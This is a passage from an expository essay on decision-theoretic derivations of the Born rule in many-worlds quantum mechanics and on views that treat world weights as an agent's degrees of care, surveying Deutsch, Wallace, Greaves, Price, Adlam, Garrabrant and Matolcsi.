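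With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, erasure no longer makes the two bets equivalent, because one leaves the prize in a branch of weight 2/3 and the other in a branch of weight 1/3. Deutsch's solution is to split the heavier branch. Before anyone looks, the experimenter links the coin to another quantum system with three distinguishable states, A, B and C. If the coin is heads, the system goes into an equal superposition of A and B. If it is tails, the system goes into C. A and B each get a weight of 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, and C also has 1/3, so reading the second system produces three branches of equal weight. A bet worth 9 units of utility on heads and nothing on tails pays out in A and B, so its value is

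(9 + 9 + 0) / 3 = 6

This equals 2/3 × 9, the value the Born rule gives. Measuring the coin directly would have left one heads branch and one tails branch. If the bet is worth the same either way, it is worth 6 in that case too. For any weights m/n and (n − m)/n, the same method gives m equally weighted branches for one outcome and n − m for the other. Later stages of the proof extend the result to irrational weights.

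The argument relies on several assumptions about what a rational agent is like, and different versions of the proof use slightly different sets. These are the main ones:

- Her preferences are consistent in the ordinary sense. If she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she prefers X to Z. She also prefers an act that gives some of her successors more and none of them less, a principle called dominance.
- She gives the same value to two mathematical descriptions of one physical situation (physicality).
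- She doesn't care how an apparatus measures the coin, as long as it measures the same quantity on the same quantum state and attaches the same prizes to the same results (measurement neutrality).
- She is indifferent to mere branching. Splitting into several successors who all end up with the same thing is neither good nor bad for her.
- She doesn't overrule her successors in advance. If none of them would prefer to switch to a different option after the split, she doesn't prefer it for them beforehand (diachronic consistency).
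- If she prefers one bet to another, she still does after a small enough change to both (continuity).

Greaves highlights the role of measurement neutrality, which Deutsch had assumed without stating it. This is the assumption that a rational agent doesn't care how a measurement is carried out. It is harder to justify than indifference to the color of the apparatus, because the direct measurement leaves one winner and one loser, while the roundabout one leaves two winners and one loser. Somebody who cares how many of her successors win has a reason to prefer the roundabout measurement, and calling that preference irrational just assumes that she is wrong.

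### Counting branches

The obvious rival rule is to count all successors equally, on the grounds that they are equally real. Under this rule, she divides her concern evenly between heads and tails if she measures the coin directly, but gives heads two thirds of it if she uses the roundabout measurement.

Wallace (2005), in *Three kinds of branching universe*, an unpublished paper that he warns he may no longer endorse, tests the rule of counting branches equally in an imaginary universe whose branches have no weights. In the first case, a coin lands heads in one branch and tails in the other, and somebody in the heads branch then flips a second coin. Heads on the first coin should get 1/2, since the first flip made two branches. In the second case, a single event makes three branches at once, labelled heads-heads, heads-tails and tails, so heads on the first coin gets 2/3. Suppose the agent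 has bet on heads on the first coin, collects her winnings only after all the branching is over, and then has the records erased. Both cases end with the same three branches, two with winnings and one without. She should value the bet equally in both, but counting branches values it at 1/2 of the prize in the first case and 2/3 in the second.

Weights remove the contradiction because a branch's weight equals the total weight of the branches it splits into. If the flips are fair, two successive flips give the winners a total weight of 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, while an equal three-way split gives them 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. The final states differ in weight, so the agent may value them differently.

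Someone who counts branches could reply that she counts only the final ones, so heads gets 2/3 in both cases. She would then have to give up indifference to mere branching. Branching also never stops, so, as Wallace points out, she could not evaluate a bet without working out how much branching it will lead to over the whole lifetime of the universe.

The usual, more basic objection to counting is that branches have no definite number. Branches form by decoherence, the process in which parts of the quantum state stop interfering with each other as they interact with their surroundings. This process has no sharp boundaries, and Greaves gives three reasons why it yields no count. Dividing the quantum state slightly differently can change the number of branches enormously. Nothing determines how finely to divide it. And many of the interactions that cause branching depend on position, which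 varies continuously. Wallace (2026) writes in *The Case for the Everett Multiverse* that a description with 100 branches can give way to a finer one with 10,000, and that the ratios between kinds of branch need not stay even roughly the same. He concludes that there is "not even an approximate fact of the matter" about how many branches there are. Dividing the state differently hardly changes the total weight of all the heads branches, however.

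This reply defeats the rule of counting branches. It also supports indifference to mere branching, since nobody can sensibly care about a number that doesn't exist. But it doesn't show that we should weight branches by squared amplitude instead. Price suggests that someone might give equal consideration to every outcome with a nonzero weight, without counting branches. The vagueness of branches wouldn't undermine her view, and might even support it.

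Her rule would be useless in practice, however, because almost anything that can happen has some nonzero amplitude. In *Has the Born rule been proven?*, the physicist Jerry Finkelstein (2009) describes a similar agent, the Stoic, who reasons that whichever bet he takes, all the money in the universe will tunnel into his pocket in some branch. He expects to be in that branch, so he values all bets equally. Finkelstein argues that the Stoic satisfies every axiom in the 2009 version of Wallace's proof and still ignores the Born rule. The example exposes a gap in the proof, because one can dismiss the Stoic's lucky branch only by saying that its tiny weight makes it unimportant, which is what the proof was supposed to establish.

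In 2021 the philosopher Simon Saunders proposed a version of counting that includes only histories with equal amplitudes, which does give the Born rule. *Many Retrocausal Worlds* objects that neither Saunders's own view of probability nor the basic postulates of quantum mechanics give a reason to count in those particular units.

### More of one successor than another

Greaves accepts the weights but not the claim that Deutsch and Wallace have proved them. In her example, she chooses whether to sign a form before a quantum measurement. If she signs, her spin-up successor will have to eat olives, which she hates, and her spin-down successor will get chocolate. If she doesn't sign, neither successor gets anything. Say chocolate is worth 1, nothing is worth 0 and olives are worth −1. If spin-down has a weight of 2/3, signing scores 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, so she signs. She does so because she cares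 more about the spin-down successor. She isn't gambling on getting the chocolate, since she knows exactly what will happen to both successors.

Greaves draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that what matters in survival is that some future person has the right psychological and causal connections to the present one. All of an agent's successors have these connections, so she should care about all of them, but Parfit's view doesn't settle how much she should care about each. Greaves proposes that she weight her care for each successor by the squared amplitude of that successor's branch. This caring measure is the forerunner of the idea that an agent's weights on all possible universes express how much she cares about them.

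Greaves's reading makes measurement neutrality much less appealing. If the agent were uncertain which result she would see, she would naturally not care how the apparatus worked. But once she is dividing her concern among several real people, the structure of the branching might well matter to her. Greaves therefore accepts as a basic principle that a rational agent cares in proportion to squared amplitude, and uses the Deutsch-Wallace proof only to show that the principle is coherent. She compares the principle with ordinary self-interest. If my future self is just a later person with the right connections to me, I can't give a deeper reason for caring about him in particular, but few people think this makes prudence irrational.

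Vaidman calls the weight the "measure of existence", which comes closer to a reason for giving heavier branches more weight in decisions. Greaves finds the phrase "somewhat appropriate" and thinks one can say that there is more of the heavier successor, although she insists that the lighter one is no less real. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, Price replies that he can't see how this distinction helps. He asks why, if someone is in pain, it should matter how much that person exists, as opposed to whether they do.

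Vaidman's weight belongs to the branch, so everybody in the branch shares it, while Greaves's describes how strongly one person is connected to her own successors. The difference matters once strangers are involved. Emily Adlam and Barandes (2026), in *Against Many Worlds*, object to adding a branch weight to the theory as a law of physics. They argue that branches emerge from the quantum state as tables emerge from chemistry, so a separate law can't set their weights, just as a chemist who has derived the existence of tables can't decree that they are all yellow.

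Wallace raised a related worry in 2005. If a detector could display the weight of your branch, the reading would have no effect on your health, your money or your friendships, so why should your earlier self have cared about it? He answers that nobody could build such a detector, even in principle. Any branch divides into finer ones, so there is no such thing as the weight of "my branch", only the weight of an event such as the coin landing heads. This answers the worry about the detector, but it also makes it harder to think of each person as having a definite amount of existence.

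Greaves also hopes that her caring measure can explain why experiments support quantum mechanics. An agent's degree of care determines the odds at which she will bet, and Greaves argues that this is enough to justify updating on evidence in the usual way. Price doubts this, because anyone who believes in many worlds knows that heads occurs in some branch whether its weight is 0.9 or 0.1, so she seems to learn nothing about the weight from seeing heads. The same problem arises in a universe so big that every possible value of a constant is observed by somebody. Greaves considers it absurd to conclude that such observations are uninformative, and takes this as a sign that the problem is with the updating rule, while Price suspects that it is with many worlds.

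### Why should anyone follow the rule?

Adlam and Barandes make a more general objection to the decision-theoretic proof. When someone recommends a way of being rational, we can fairly ask what it is good for, and the natural answer is that it makes success more likely. A defender of many worlds can't give that answer before establishing what "likely" means. In some branches, people do the opposite of what good sense recommends and succeed every time. Adlam and Barandes call them Costanza agents, after a character in the sitcom *Seinfeld*. The defender can't dismiss them as improbable, because the proof is meant to explain improbability.

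The same point affects the standard argument against inconsistent betting odds, that a clever bookmaker could offer someone who holds them a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Under the many-worlds interpretation, there is always some branch in which the bookmaker forgets to collect, so the bets don't lose money in every branch.

Defenders answer that ordinary probability has the same problem. The philosopher David Papineau argued in 1996 that nobody has a good explanation of why we should act on objective probabilities even in a single world. We want good results, and acting on the probabilities doesn't guarantee them. If one-world theorists may treat the link between probability and action as basic, so may many-worlds theorists. Price thinks this misdescribes the ordinary case. He compares a probability to a map that people draw to find water, so there is no mystery about why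 they use it for that. In his view, probabilities are guides for people who have to act without knowing what will happen, and the agent in Greaves's example already knows what will happen.

Papineau's comparison seems fair, and it is enough to make Greaves's position respectable, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that someone who rejects the weights is making a mistake in reasoning. Price's Heretic, for example, knows that a coin has equal amplitudes, but she divides her concern as if the weights were 1/3 and 2/3, so she prefers to bet on tails. Wallace would reply that after erasure, both bets leave the world in exactly the same state. She can answer that she cares which way the winner's coin landed before the erasure. This preference is strange, and it conflicts with the assumption that she cares only about the prize, but strange preferences are not usually enough to make someone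 irrational.

Some derivations of the Born rule avoid decision theory. *The Quantum Measurement Problem* (2025) describes two. Sean Carroll and Charles Sebens consider an observer whose world has split but who has not yet seen the result, and they derive the rule from how confident she should be about which branch she is in. Anthony Short starts from three conditions: that probability depends only on the present state, that only branches with nonzero amplitude count, and that probability can't flow between worlds that don't interact. Only the Born rule satisfies all three. Both arguments depend on there being some probability to distribute, which Adlam and Barandes deny. They compare many worlds to a dartboard at which nobody throws. Without a thrower, even perfect symmetry in the board is no reason to expect a dart in one place more than in another. This comparison is less damaging to Greaves,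 who isn't predicting where a dart will land, but she still has to explain why branches with larger squared amplitudes deserve more concern.

*Many Retrocausal Worlds* concludes that the many-worlds interpretation still suffers from both the incoherence problem and the quantitative problem, because recent accounts depend too heavily on probability theory itself. The paper proposes its own solution, which spreads belief over regions of a quantum state that extends through time, so its assessment of competing accounts is not neutral. But *An Introduction to the Foundations and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (2026), which has no rival theory to promote, also reports that physicists and philosophers are still debating why the weights should be squared amplitudes. Wallace (2026) is more confident, and holds that if quantum mechanics is correct, objective probabilities are branch weights,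 and that the link between probability and belief may follow from weaker assumptions than it would in a single world.

### Fairness among successors

Price's best-known objection is that a quantum bet affects a group of real people, and that adding up their gains and losses is not the only reasonable way to treat a group. He imagines losing his right leg to a shark. Surgeons offer to copy his left leg and attach the copy, and he agrees because the risks are small. Then he learns that the clinic will copy his whole body, take the good leg from the copy and leave a legless twin in another ward. He minds this far more than he minded the risk, and he isn't comforted to hear that the other ward is in a branch of very low weight. The unlucky patient certainly exists if there are many worlds, whereas he would probably never have existed if there were only one.

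Part of this objection is that adding up outcomes ignores how equally they are distributed. Price considers leaving $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. Dominance favours the second will, since nobody gets less and six get more, but many parents would think it unfair. Finkelstein gives a similar example of an agent who wants his successors to fare as equally as possible. This agent prefers a bet that pays $2 or $3 at equal weights to one that pays $1 or $4, although both average $2.50.

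Greaves replies that the children are different people, whereas all the successors are the agent herself, as in ordinary decisions under uncertainty. Price doesn't think this matters, because people on their deathbeds still make decisions about events they won't live to see. On his view, decision theory depends only on what the agent cares about now, and she may care about fairness.

Wallace replies that the egalitarian will come into conflict with his own successors. Suppose Price's seven children are seven successors, six of whom can each take an extra $100 after the split. Each of the six will take it, because none of them shares the original agent's wish for equality across branches. The original agent would want to stop them, which violates diachronic consistency. Finkelstein answers that people often have concerns that their future selves will not share, and that this is also true of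 followers of the Born rule, who care about the weights of the branches before the split but whose successors do not. Wallace concedes that an occasional conflict might not be irrational, but argues that constant conflict would make it impossible to act at all, since we branch trillions of times per second. Finkelstein points out that nobody makes decisions trillions of times per second.

Finkelstein seems to have the stronger argument in this exchange, so it is doubtful that rationality requires an agent to maximize a weighted sum. But someone who cares about fairness can still use the weights. She might mind a legless successor less at a weight of 0.001 than at 0.5, and then distribute benefits more evenly than she would by maximizing the weighted sum. The other part of Price's objection, that low weight is no excuse for ignoring real pain, is more fundamental. So far the main answer is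 Greaves's view that rational care just is care in proportion to weight.

### Strangers in other branches

The Deutsch-Wallace proof is about an agent and her own successors, but it extends fairly easily to other people in her future branches. Price argues that if a caring measure works at all, it should discount anything of value in a future branch, whoever enjoys it. Greaves also allows that the successor relation may hold between whole branches rather than persons. An agent who cares about her neighbour and gives tails half the weight of heads would then give the neighbour's welfare half as much weight in tails as in heads.

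Branches that have already split off are harder to weigh. The states Wallace compares are the possible futures of the person placing the bet, and he explicitly excludes branches already disconnected from hers. Suppose a world splits at noon into East, with a weight of 0.9, and West, with a weight of 0.1. At one o'clock Ann, who is in East, has to make a plan. She can use the squared amplitudes, rescaled to add up to 1, to divide her concern among her own future branches, but they don't determine how much she should care about anyone in West.

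She needs three more principles to get one. First, she has to care about people in West, even though her choices could affect them only through something like acausal trade, not by ordinary physical means. Second, she has to keep using the weights from noon, as updateless decision theory recommends, instead of rescaling them now that she knows she is in East. Third, she has to use a branch's weight to decide how much a stranger's welfare counts, as well as to plan for herself. If she accepts all three, a benefit in West counts for one ninth as much as the same benefit in East.

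None of the proof's axioms supplies the second principle. If Ann could give up 1 unit of welfare in East so that somebody in West gained 20, an impartial person at noon would approve, because −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 1.1. Ann would refuse if she cared only about her own future. Diachronic consistency rules out such disagreement between earlier and later selves, but it doesn't determine which self should defer to the other.

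Vaidman's reading makes the third principle easier to accept, since everyone in West has the same measure of existence as West itself. On Greaves's reading, the principle is an additional moral claim, because Ann's connection to her successors has no bearing on people who aren't her successors. Price's question about real pain is also hardest to answer for these people. Ann can at least defend discounting her own unlikely successors as part of a policy that she expects to serve her well on the whole, but a stranger in West gets nothing from that policy.

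### Quantum immortality

Quantum suicide is a useful test of how the weights work, because it separates an agent's total weight from how she divides it among her successors. In the version Wallace discusses, a completely selfish person accepts a bet that gives her a large prize in some branches and kills her instantly and painlessly in the others. All her surviving successors have the prize, so it seems she can't lose. Quantum immortality extends this reasoning to every danger. Since a person nearly always survives in some branch, she should supposedly expect to live forever.

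Suppose the bet kills her in half of the weight, and she values death at 0, her current life at 1, and a life with the prize at 1.5. By the original weights, the bet is worth 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.75, which is less than the 1 she gets by declining. The bet looks attractive only if she rescales the survivors' weight from 0.5 to 1, which raises its value to 1.5. If she plays ten times, she survives in 1/1,024 of the original weight and leaves a grieving family in the rest. Her survivors will remember winning ten times in a row, but that is no evidence that playing was wise, because they would remember the same thing even if it had been a terrible decision.

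The Deutsch-Wallace rule doesn't require her to use the original weights, because the proof doesn't establish what value an empty branch has for someone who cares only about her own experiences. Wallace is sceptical of quantum suicide and notes that it violates dominance. A prize in every branch should be better than a prize in some and death in the rest, but the player has to regard them as equally good. He also thinks the case is too contrived to threaten the rule in ordinary life, since it requires an instant death and a person who cares about nobody else.

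Continuity is also a problem for the believer in quantum immortality. Finkelstein imagines an agent so frail that he dies of disappointment unless he wins the largest prize on offer. For this agent, a winning branch with a weight of one in a trillion is as good as certain victory, but a branch with a weight of exactly zero is worth nothing. Wallace's general answer to such preferences is that nobody can measure weights precisely enough to tell a tiny one from zero. The same answer applies to a believer who relies on a tiny surviving weight.

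Whether the player may rescale the weights to count only the branches where she survives also affects how she may treat strangers. If people in a low-weight branch count for less because of its weight, then her own loss of weight is a real loss that rescaling can't erase. But if she may rescale, so may the people in any low-weight branch, and by their own reckoning their lives count in full.

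## Weighting worlds by how much an agent cares

Greaves's caring measure covers only an agent's own successors, and its weights come from physics. Several writers have since extended the idea to every possible world. They treat a world's weight as one of the agent's preferences, like her concern for her children, and hold that there is no further fact about how real that world is.

### The same choices under two descriptions

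The main argument for this view is that choices depend only on the product of weight and utility. Suppose an agent can choose among three actions that bring different benefits to two worlds. In one description, World 1 is four times as real as World 2, with measures of 0.8 and 0.2, and she values a benefit equally wherever it falls. In the other, each world has a measure of 0.5, but she multiplies benefits in World 1 by 1.6 and benefits in World 2 by 0.4.

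| Act | Benefit in World 1 | Benefit in World 2 | Score if World 2 is less real | Score if she cares less about World 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.5 × 16 = 8 |
| B | 0 | 30 | 0.2 × 30 = 6 | 0.5 × 12 = 6 |
| C | 6 | 12 | 4.8 + 2.4 = 7.2 | 4.8 + 2.4 = 7.2 |

She does A either way, and she would rather do C than B. The scores would match for any other act too, so nobody could tell from a lifetime of her choices whether she thinks World 2 is less real or cares less about it. The usual assumption that a benefit is worth the same in every world would beg the question, because the dispute is about whether an agent's concern for a world has to depend on how real it is.

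A believer in realityfluid can read the table the other way just as well, saying that she cares equally about everyone and that her choices show how real she takes each world to be. Deciding between the two readings requires evidence that bears on measure alone. For ordinary chances, anyone can get such evidence by tossing a coin a thousand times, but there is no such evidence for whole universes. Christiano, who had worked on UDASSA a few years earlier, wrote in a LessWrong comment that he would be mildly surprised if reality fluid turned out to mean anything, because people in a universe without any would have all the same evidence for it that we do. He suspects that even the question of what the physical world looks like is partly a matter of preference. Dai had leaned towards the caring interpretation for a different reason, that people may have arbitrary values. Christiano's argument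 seems stronger, since it also counts against a measure that isn't arbitrary.

### Credences that encode goals

Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, reaches a similar conclusion by looking at what people do when they are unsure where they are. Someone who wakes up without a clock doesn't know what time it is, but her body's sleep processes determined when she woke, so facts about sleep can make one guess better than another. Now suppose someone learns that he has a perfect duplicate, with the same memories and experiences. He may know every physical fact about both and still not know whether he is the original or the duplicate, and no physical process placed "him" in one body or the other. Adlam calls this pure self-locating uncertainty.

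She adapts an example from the philosopher David Albert. While a woman sleeps, technicians make five copies of her and destroy the original. They randomly assign the copies the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, then keep them in a coma for a year, feeding each one in proportion to her number. When the copies wake, each bets on her number before she can learn anything about her body. All five reason identically, so they have to adopt the same strategy.

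If they want the largest total winnings for the five of them, they bet on 1, because that bet wins for two copies and any other wins for only one. But they might care about winnings in proportion to body mass, on the grounds that there is more of a heavier person. If their masses match their numbers, the copy numbered 10 has 10/18 of the total and the two numbered 1 have 2/18 between them, so all five bet on 10. In general, if cᵢ is how much they care about copy i's winnings, they should bet as if the probability of being copy i were

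pᵢ = cᵢ / (c₁ + c₂ + … + c₅)

Someone who bets on an ordinary die and wants to win as much money as possible still has to roll the die or examine it before she knows what odds to accept, whereas the copies have nothing left to find out once they have decided whose winnings count. Adlam concludes that the copies' probabilities encode their goals, and that practical rationality can't require one set of probabilities over another. It may rule out negative weights, because copies who used them would accept bets on which every one of them loses. A person may also reasonably decide not to care what Boltzmann brains win, since they vanish before they can spend it, and she will then bet as if she is certain not to be one.

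One objection is that a copy who is about to see her number wants to know what to expect, and that asking whose winnings she cares about changes the subject. Adlam answers that the aim of believing truths also leaves open which copies count. Before calling a probability a good guide to the truth, we have to say for which copies it is good, and that choice settles the probability. Even if the copy insists that she means herself, she can't test her probabilities by following herself through many repetitions, because a track record would distinguish her from the others and turn the case into ordinary uncertainty.

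Adlam treats a whole multiverse as one possible world, because its universes usually share causes or could in principle interact. Her argument therefore applies directly to quantum branches and to distant regions of space. Tegmark's Level IV structures share no causes, so her reason for treating a multiverse as one world doesn't apply to them. Still, if all of them exist, a person who asks which one she is in seems to be in much the same position as the duplicate.

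Adlam uses the argument to weaken the conclusions that scientists draw from self-locating probabilities, not as a foundation for weighting worlds. Someone who accepts it and argues that we probably live in a simulation, for example, should add that this holds only for people who care equally about all their identical copies.

### Preferences without existence

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant gave the caring view its best-known form in a 2014 LessWrong post, *Preferences without Existence*. He believes that we live among all mathematically possible worlds and that none of them exists more than any other. His post is an imaginary conversation about creatures that evolve inside a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that follows a fixed rule. One speaker hopes that the creatures will survive. He still hopes so after hearing that the researchers have stopped the simulation, because he cares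 about what the rule leads to, whether or not anyone runs it. He cares much less when he hears that the rule takes millions of bits to describe. Simpler worlds matter more to him, and he presents this as a personal preference.

An agent with this preference doesn't need to use Solomonoff induction to work out which worlds are likely to exist. She cares so little about Matolcsi's world in which the sun stops rising that she prepares for a sunrise, just as a believer in realityfluid would. If someone asks whether she expects the sun to rise, she can answer that she acts in every way as if it will, and ask what else expecting it would involve. Garrabrant's speaker answers similarly when asked why the world looks so simple, saying that this would be a surprising coincidence only if simple worlds were unlikely, and that calling them unlikely already assumes a measure.

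Benya (2014), in *I like simplicity, but not THAT much*, accepts much of this and shows how strange it is. Suppose physicists discover very simple laws that fit every experiment. Now imagine an Earth where those laws always hold, except that somebody interfered once to stop orchids from evolving. Scientists there would run the same experiments and wrongly conclude that the simple laws alone had produced their history. For all we know, our own history includes such an interference, one that gave us orchids. Most of the possible people who think they live in a simple world are wrong. On the caring view, they should still act as if they are right, because the few who are right matter the most.

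Benya doubts that the discount should be so large. A bell might ring and a voice might tell everyone on Earth that all mathematical worlds exist and have no measure. If adding this event to a world's description takes 1,000 bits, the world has only 2^(−1000) of the weight of the same world without the event, and planning for it would be a waste of time. Benya cares less about a world with one such event, but nowhere near that much less. This makes attractive a mixed policy of acting as if existence might come in degrees, and continuing to investigate whether it does, until something as disorderly as the voice happens.

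Garrabrant replied that the steep discount is fairer than it looks. Suppose each world is an endless string of bits that begins with a program and continues at random. Someone who cares equally about all the strings will care more about simple worlds, because shorter programs begin more of the strings. Benya answered that this doesn't address the problem, and Garrabrant's argument does seem to explain the discount without making it less steep.

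Dai was also wary that simplicity might distract us from finding out what we do care about. He pointed out in the same discussion that a brain holds a finite amount of information, so no human way of dividing care among worlds can differ too much from some version of the universal distribution. An agent that uses the universal distribution will therefore look fairly reasonable to us even if its values are not ours.

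### Matolcsi's bounded distributions

Matolcsi (2026), in *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, takes Dai's suspicion much further. He calls his scheme Optimization with Subjective Allocation of Care, or OSAC. A distribution, in his sense, is one way of spreading weight over worlds and the moments within them. An agent cares about many distributions, some more than others, and scores an act by

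V(a) = Σ c(d) × G(d, a)

Here c(d) is how much she cares about distribution d. G(d, a) is the average goodness of what d covers if she and everyone whose choice is logically tied to hers take action a. G has a fixed upper limit, say 1.

One of his illustrations is a distribution over all of space and time, with a discount of 1% per billion years from the Big Bang. If she gives it a weight of 2%, filling the universe with joy would gain her the full 2%, and raising the joyful share of the distribution from 0.002 to 0.003 would gain her 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.00002. If astronomers find that there are a hundred times as many stars as they thought, the most she can gain is still 2%. If she and those like her can affect almost none of space and time, she has to give up on the 2% and base her decisions on her other distributions. The limits prevent the prospect of infinite value in any one distribution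 from determining all her decisions.

Matolcsi gives all the distributions based on mathematical simplicity, together, about 0.1% of his initial care. As a mathematician he finds simplicity attractive, but he finds it about as compelling to give half his care to the most dramatic possible world, a quarter to the next most dramatic, and so on. He also cares about improving the worst and the best moments anywhere. He calls such distributions "mystical". He thinks people who start from simplicity are cheating, because it appeals to them only after they have seen physics succeed. He imagines a voice from a burning bush announcing that this is the most just and merciful world, full of spirits and miracles. He thinks it would be absurd to walk away because one had already decided to care only about simple worlds.

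He nevertheless acts almost entirely as if the world were physically simple, for reasons that he puts into rough numbers:

1. Someone who sees a world with simple laws can directly affect the 0.1% of his care that goes to simple worlds.
2. To affect the other 99.9%, he needs a story, such as a god in the most dramatic world who recruits helpers from places with tidy physics. Matolcsi gives 0.1% to the idea that tidy physics is the best route to any particular mystical distribution, then cuts this to a quarter because the story is so unnatural. That leaves 99.9% × 0.1% × 1/4, or about 0.025%.
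3. The mystical distributions therefore account for 0.025/(0.1 + 0.025) = 20% of his influence on what he cares about.
4. He seems to live at an especially important time, which greatly increases his influence on simple worlds but might mean nothing to the god. He lowers the 20% to 10%.
5. He has hardly any idea what would help under the mystical stories, and this brings the figure down to 1%.

With the remaining 1% in mind, he tries to become someone who would use power well in an unfamiliar world, and he thinks he should perhaps call his grandparents a bit more often.

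Matolcsi admits that he made the numbers up. The exact value of 0.1% hardly matters, since using 1% in both places still gives about 20%, but using the same figure in both places matters a great deal. When a reader asked why the two quantities should be related, he answered that both depend on how odd it is to single out simple physics, whether a human or a god does it. His return to ordinary behavior therefore depends on a guess about what gods like. If gods favored simple physics more, and the second figure were 10%, the mystical distributions would start with about 2.5% against 0.1% for the simple ones, and would hold 96% of his influence at the third step.

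The averages also lead to a conclusion Matolcsi finds uncomfortable. Suppose one distribution gives every life in the quantum multiverse equal weight, and a cruel civilization in another branch has filled its stars with a trillion miserable lives. If humanity fills its own stars with a trillion good lives, the miserable share of the distribution falls from all to half. Even someone who wants only to reduce suffering would have a reason to do this, although it helps none of the victims. Matolcsi allows that one could avoid the conclusion by caring only about physically defined distributions, which count empty space as well as lives, but he still gives some weight to averages over living beings.

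### Can caring make a belief true?

If weights are preferences, people may seem free to believe whatever they like. A commenter on *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* complained that the prior used in science allows horrible things to happen to him, such as being killed. He asked why, if no fact settles which worlds are real, he shouldn't adopt a "wishful thinking" prior, on which everything works out as he would like.

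Dai replied that thinking something doesn't make it so, and that the commenter presumably cares about more than the lucky worlds. Giving a world a lot of weight means that a dollar there matters more to the agent than a dollar elsewhere, not that the agent wants that world to be the actual one. Suppose a woman gives all her weight to the worlds where her lottery ticket wins. She will gladly spend her savings on tickets, and she will be poor in all the worlds where they lose. Her weighting doesn't reduce the hardship in those worlds, but she ignores it when she makes decisions.

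Dai then asked what the commenter would do if given a watertight argument that all possible worlds are real. If he would not put all his money into lottery tickets, Dai argued, he already cared about the worlds in which he would lose it. The commenter agreed that this was a good point, but added that he had tried wishful thinking when he was younger and it had failed, which he took as evidence about the kind of world he was in.

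The caring view can account for such evidence by having the agent choose a plan that says what to do after each observation. Matolcsi gives the example of someone who cares about worlds with dragons and worlds without them. Say she gives each kind half her care, and she loses 1 point for buying a sword and 10 for meeting a dragon unarmed. Always buying a sword scores −1, and never buying one scores −5. Buying one only after seeing dragons scores −0.5, because she buys it only in the worlds that have them. If she sees no dragons, she follows that plan and doesn't buy a sword, but she still cares about each kind of world as much as before.

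### Other powers of the amplitude

Quantum branches provide a harder test, because physics gives each one an amplitude that an agent could misuse. Suppose the coin has squared amplitudes of 0.8 for heads and 0.2 for tails, and an agent cares about each branch in proportion to the fourth power of its amplitude. The fourth powers are 0.64 and 0.04, so she gives heads 94% of her care and will pay up to 94 for a ticket that pays 100 on heads.

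Suppose she buys a hundred such tickets, one per toss, for 90 each. In the branches that hold most of the squared amplitude, about 80 tickets pay out and she loses 1,000. She can reply that she cares most about the branches with about 94 heads, where she gains 400. By her own standard she has done well, and anyone who objects that those branches are unlikely is using the weights she rejects.

She gets into real trouble when branches divide. If a branch of amplitude a splits into n equal branches, each has an amplitude of a/√n. Weighting by the k-th power then gives them a total of

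n × (a/√n)^k = a^k × n^(1 − k/2)

This equals the original weight, a^k, only if k is 2. For any other k, a split changes the weight she assigns even if it changes nothing she cares about.

A dealer could exploit this. Suppose a second device splits the heads branch into 16 equal parts and leaves tails whole. Each part has a squared amplitude of 0.05 and a fourth power of 0.0025, so the 16 together have a weight of 0.04, the same as tails. The agent values a ticket on heads at 94 if it pays before the split, but at 50 if it pays afterwards. The dealer sells her an early ticket for 90 and buys a late one from her for 55. The two payments of 100 cancel out on heads, and neither ticket pays on tails, so she loses 35 either way.

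She could avoid the loss by looking only at the final branches, but this has the same problem as counting branches. A better option is to assign 94% to heads directly and divide that weight among all later branches in proportion to squared amplitude. Her weights then add up properly, and the dealer can't guarantee her a loss. So the test rules out using a different power throughout, but not strange weights. This fits Adlam's conclusion that consistency excludes very little.

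### Is any weighting as good as another?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who says he had tried to believe something like Garrabrant's view, thinks this freedom makes the view too easy to defend. In the comments on Benya's post, he imagines someone who believes that a teapot orbits between Mars and Jupiter. If reality is big enough, infinitely many copies of this person live in solar systems with such a teapot. The believer can say he gives those copies more weight, and act on his belief without making any mistake. Kokotajlo argues that since people can rescue any theory by adjusting their values in this way, the fact that the caring view recommends ordinary behavior doesn't count in its favor.

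Garrabrant conceded that there is no objective difference between the teapot believer's weights and his own. He compared the matter to morality. Killing is bad from his point of view, and it would still be bad if he changed his mind. In the same way, simple worlds matter more from his point of view. This is consistent, but Kokotajlo seems right that the view's agreement with common sense can't count as evidence for it, since the view could have agreed with anything.

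Kokotajlo also doubts that people like Garrabrant really value simplicity. He suspects that if someone proved the existence of an objective measure favoring simple worlds, they would be delighted and go back to valuing every world equally. Garrabrant replied that he has only one weight for each world, and that an objective measure would replace his own. This partly confirms the suspicion. By contrast, a mother would not love her child less if she learned that the child ranked low on some objective scale of lovableness. If Garrabrant would give up his weights on learning a fact, they seem less like a deep preference than like his best guess at that fact, or a substitute for it.

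Matolcsi has a related worry that his own scheme lets him make up weights until each puzzle comes out the way he wants. One of his examples shows how freely he can choose them. Suppose physicists find two theories equally plausible, and both say there are a million universes, each with a different value of some physical constant. On theory A all of them can support life, and on theory B only one can. Some methods of reasoning about one's own location make B a million times less credible than A as soon as anyone notices that she is alive, which Matolcsi considers much too harsh.

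He gives a weight of 0.5p to the habitable universes of both theories together, where p is the weight of the whole collection, and another 0.05p each to the habitable universes of A alone and those of B alone. If these are the only distributions he can affect, B's share of his influence is 0.05/(0.5 + 0.05 + 0.05), or 8.3%, which he thinks sounds about right. But his rules require only that equally plausible theories get equal weights, and that the parts together get less than the whole they divide. Weights of just under 0.25p each would also satisfy these rules and would raise B's share to almost 25%, while weights near zero would lower it to almost zero.

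This flexibility is less of a problem if the scheme is meant to help people work out their own values than if it is meant to tell them what to believe. Matolcsi sensibly suggests checking whether different people who use OSAC on new puzzles reach similar conclusions.

### When neither agent is mistaken

Suppose Ann gives World 1 a weight of 0.9 and World 2 a weight of 0.1, while Ben does the reverse. They agree about what each world contains. An act with a benefit of 1 in World 1 and a loss of 1 in World 2 scores 0.8 for Ann and −0.8 for Ben. Ann should do it and Ben should not, and neither can give the other a reason to switch.

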